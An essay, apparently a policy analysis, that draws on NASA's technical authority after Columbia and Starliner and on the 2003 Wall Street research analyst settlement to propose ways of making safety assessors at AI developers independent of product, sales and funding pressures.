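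The scheme is narrower than the board intended. Under the governance rules in NASA's *Traceability of SMARTS Requirements from Document*, engineering sets the lower-level technical requirements and approves exceptions to them, but the mission directorates keep control of the top-level requirements. A directorate could make the engineers' job easier by writing an undemanding top-level requirement, without asking for a waiver.

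The arrangement has lasted. NASA's management councils examined it in 2018 as part of a wider review of how the agency was run, and NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) records that they left its structure and scope unchanged. That is better than the agency's record after 1986, but it does not show that the arrangement prevented accidents.

The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether NASA's reforms worked either. The shuttle flew 22 more times after the loss of *Columbia* and lost no more crews. But it had lost two in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is (1 − 2/113)²², or about 68%. NASA would probably have had a clean record even if its reforms had achieved nothing. Similarly, if an AI developer reorganised its safety staff and then went three years without a disaster, that wouldn't show that the reorganisation had worked.

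### Starliner

A later mishap suggests some limits of technical authority. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and one astronaut had to steer by hand. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty and sent the astronauts home in a SpaceX craft.

In February 2026 NASA put the Starliner flight in its most serious class of mishap. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the "most troubling" failures were in NASA's own decision-making and leadership, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) lists the root causes the investigators identified. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and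 the company did not oversee its subcontractors closely enough. NASA's hands-off contract limited what the agency knew about the capsule's development. In the culture of NASA's commercial crew programme, the success of suppliers came before technical rigour.

NASA had a technical authority throughout, so the lack of one was not among these causes. The contract shows that engineers can do little with authority over a requirement if they cannot see whether a supplier has met it. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the cybersecurity tests that an outside company ran for it.

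The cultural problem is harder to solve by reorganising. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so that it would still have one if the other's craft was grounded. NASASpaceFlight's *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026) reports that Isaacman himself called continuous access to orbit a "national imperative". FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reports that the investigators found broader aims, including keeping two suppliers, had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Paying engineers from headquarters protects them from a programme manager's deadline, but not from a goal that headquarters shares. A scaling officer at Anthropic who believed the company had to stay ahead of its rivals would feel that pressure whoever paid her.

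Still, NASA did not let the capsule carry its crew home, even though this embarrassed both Boeing and the agency. The decision is some evidence that NASA can act on doubts, at least after the thrusters had failed publicly.

NASA also still receives warnings in public. In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called the plan for the Artemis III moon landing high risk and urged NASA not to let schedule pressure override work to reduce that risk. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* notes that the panel reports to Congress as well as to the administrator. The panel can only advise, but NASA cannot edit its conclusions before legislators read them. No outside assessor at an AI developer has a comparable right to report to a legislature.

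### Analysts who helped to win banking clients

An investment bank's research analysts study companies and advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. Its bankers earn fees by helping the same companies issue shares or buy competitors. A banker seeking a company's business therefore has a reason to want the bank's analysts not to recommend selling its shares.

During the dot-com boom, some banks gave in to this pressure. Cook, who runs FINRA, the brokerages' private regulator, writes in *Time to Move On* that twelve firms had published biased research to win favour with banking clients. Ten of the firms settled with regulators in April 2003, and the other two came under the same terms in 2004. *Tainted Stock Research Is Back Again* (2017), by the law firm Zamansky, puts the 2003 settlement at $1.4 billion.

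The settlement's terms became part of court judgments and changed how the banks managed their analysts. Research had its own reporting line, so bankers could not order an analyst to soften a report, and they could not write her performance review. Senior management set the research department's budget without the bankers' input, so an offended banker could not have the department's travel or staff cut. Bankers also lost their say in analysts' pay. Before that, an analyst could expect a better bonus for helping to win a deal, which gave her a reason to write favorable reports without being told to.

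Conversations between bankers and analysts were harder to control, and the terms often required a lawyer or compliance officer to be present, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) explains that the banks also had to make standard disclosures and fund independent research. Investors could then compare a bank's opinion with that of someone who had no deals to win.

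These terms did not give analysts power over the bankers. An analyst who thought a company was worthless could say so in print, but the bank could still help it sell shares. That suited the purpose, because her job was to inform investors, who made the final decision. An AI developer's assessor is often in a different position, because the public cannot opt out of a model's dangerous abilities if nobody acts on her finding before launch.

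### Fewer recommendations to buy

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement and the related rules. Optimistic recommendations became less common. Many brokerages also switched from a five-grade scale, typically running from "strong buy" to "strong sell", to a three-grade one.

Optimistic recommendations became more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. For example, if an analyst recommends buying 70 of the 100 companies she covers, investors learn very little from each "buy". If she recommends buying only 45, they learn more. When analysts hardly ever wrote "sell", a "hold" was often a polite warning, and investors who knew this learned a lot from it. After the reforms, a "hold" might simply be a neutral rating, so they learned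 less from it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Kadan and others concluded that the regulations had "partially achieved their goal" of reducing the influence of conflicts of interest. But part of the improvement at the settling banks could be due to the fall in share prices, new industry-wide rules or the scandal itself, rather than the settlement. Prices had collapsed shortly before the settlement, so analysts had good reasons to be more pessimistic. The new rules, from the New York Stock Exchange and NASD, another industry regulator, applied to every brokerage, whereas the settlement covered only the largest. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, found that the overall distribution of recommendations changed after these rules took effect.

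Congress's auditor, by then called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the research in 2012 and found that studies generally associated the settlement and the rules with better recommendations. Staff at FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also considered the reforms effective. The studies are better evidence than the staff's views, because the staff administered the rules they were judging, but most of the studies could establish only an association.

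Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, questioned how much harm the conflicts had done. They confirmed that banking business made analysts too optimistic, especially in the late 1990s. But they found from price and trading responses to upgrades and downgrades that investors allowed for the conflicts, even during the bubble. Shares recommended by more conflicted analysts also did no worse over the following year.

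This finding weakens the case that the banks systematically misled the market. But investors who discount everything a conflicted analyst writes also discount her honest reports. They can at least estimate the right discount from years of recommendations and share prices, whereas a senator reading an AI developer's report on biological weapons has no similar record to use.

The market's overall response may also hide a difference between professional and ordinary investors. A study of analysts' top picks twenty years after the settlement found better recommendations for institutional investors, such as pension funds, but "a different story" for ordinary ones, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*. Officials without their own AI specialists may be more like ordinary investors than pension funds.

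### The end of the settlement

The regulators never meant all the settlement's terms to be permanent. The settlement included a clause that allowed new rules to replace them, and a court order removed some provisions in 2010, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (2025). FINRA later adopted Rule 2241 on conflicts of interest in research. On 5 December 2025 the banks asked to drop the remaining terms, and the SEC agreed.

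Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) explains that the SEC agreed mainly because existing standards had largely superseded the old requirements. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called them outdated and costly. Cook also supported the decision, though he was defending the adequacy of his own organisation's rule. The SEC's consent could not end the terms without a court's approval, although Freshfields described them as formally terminated.

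Rule 2241 requires a firm to keep barriers between its bankers and analysts and to have procedures for managing conflicts, but it gives the firm more freedom in choosing them than the settlement did. Ropes & Gray reports that the banks argue this freedom allows harmless conversations that the settlement made awkward. For example, when a client asked to be introduced to somebody, a bank might have had to find a lawyer to sit in.

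A rule requiring chaperones is wasteful but easy to check, because an inspector only has to establish whether the lawyer was in the room. Under a rule based on principles, an inspector has to judge whether the firm's procedures worked. That requires more skill and more access to the firm's records, but FINRA has inspectors who do such work all the time. It is too early to know whether the change will make research more biased. Zamansky complained on a law firm's blog in 2017 that conflicted research had returned while the settlement was still in force, but that is poor evidence of a trend.

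### What an AI developer could copy

NASA's control of waivers would be the most useful of these mechanisms. When OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the ExploitGym tests, it in effect granted itself a waiver. A chief assessor or head of security with authority over containment rules could have required the testers to apply for one and explain what would replace the missing safeguards. That official might have approved the request, but the decision would have carried the official's name. The waiver could also have been set to expire after two weeks, so that it would not stay in force as the shuttle's did.

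The chief assessor would need advisers close to the work. NASA's revised scheme allows for this because its technical authorities work inside the engineering departments. A developer could likewise put an assessor who reports to the chief assessor in each large training project, and move these assessors to new projects every few years, before they start to think like the teams they work with.

AI developers could easily adopt the banks' rule on pay by giving executives responsible for products, sales or lobbying no say in assessors' bonuses or budgets. The rule would not entirely remove the conflict of interest, because many employees also own shares in the company. A bank analyst's bonus might have depended on one deal, but an assessor with a large shareholding stands to gain from every successful launch. The developer could pay assessors more in cash and less in shares, though some of the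 best candidates would then earn more by joining the product team.

Requiring chaperones when assessors talk to researchers would be a mistake. An equity analyst can do much of her work from published accounts, but an assessor needs the model itself, its logs and the people who trained it, often several times a day. Having a lawyer present at every conversation would slow the work and discourage researchers from mentioning anything embarrassing. The rule makes more sense for sales and policy staff, who rarely need to talk to an assessor about an unfinished test. If they do, they could write to the assessor and keep the message where an auditor can read it.

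Under its terms for Apollo Research, OpenAI joins conversations between its unapproved employees and Apollo's staff to protect its own information, whereas the banks' lawyers sat in to protect analysts from bankers. OpenAI's supervision may be necessary to keep trade secrets, but it doesn't make the assessor more independent.

NASA's funding is also difficult to reproduce. Congress funds the whole agency, so headquarters can pay an engineer whether or not a particular craft flies. At an AI developer, even the central budget comes from customers and investors who expect new models. Paying assessors from that budget instead of a product team's would still help, because no single product manager could then cut their funding.

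Above all, the banks could not drop the rules on their own. They needed the SEC's consent and a judge's approval to end the last of the terms, and they were still asking for this 22 years after the settlement. An AI developer that adopted the same terms voluntarily could drop them whenever it wanted, unless it had also put them into an agreement that a state can enforce, as OpenAI did with its board safety committee's powers.
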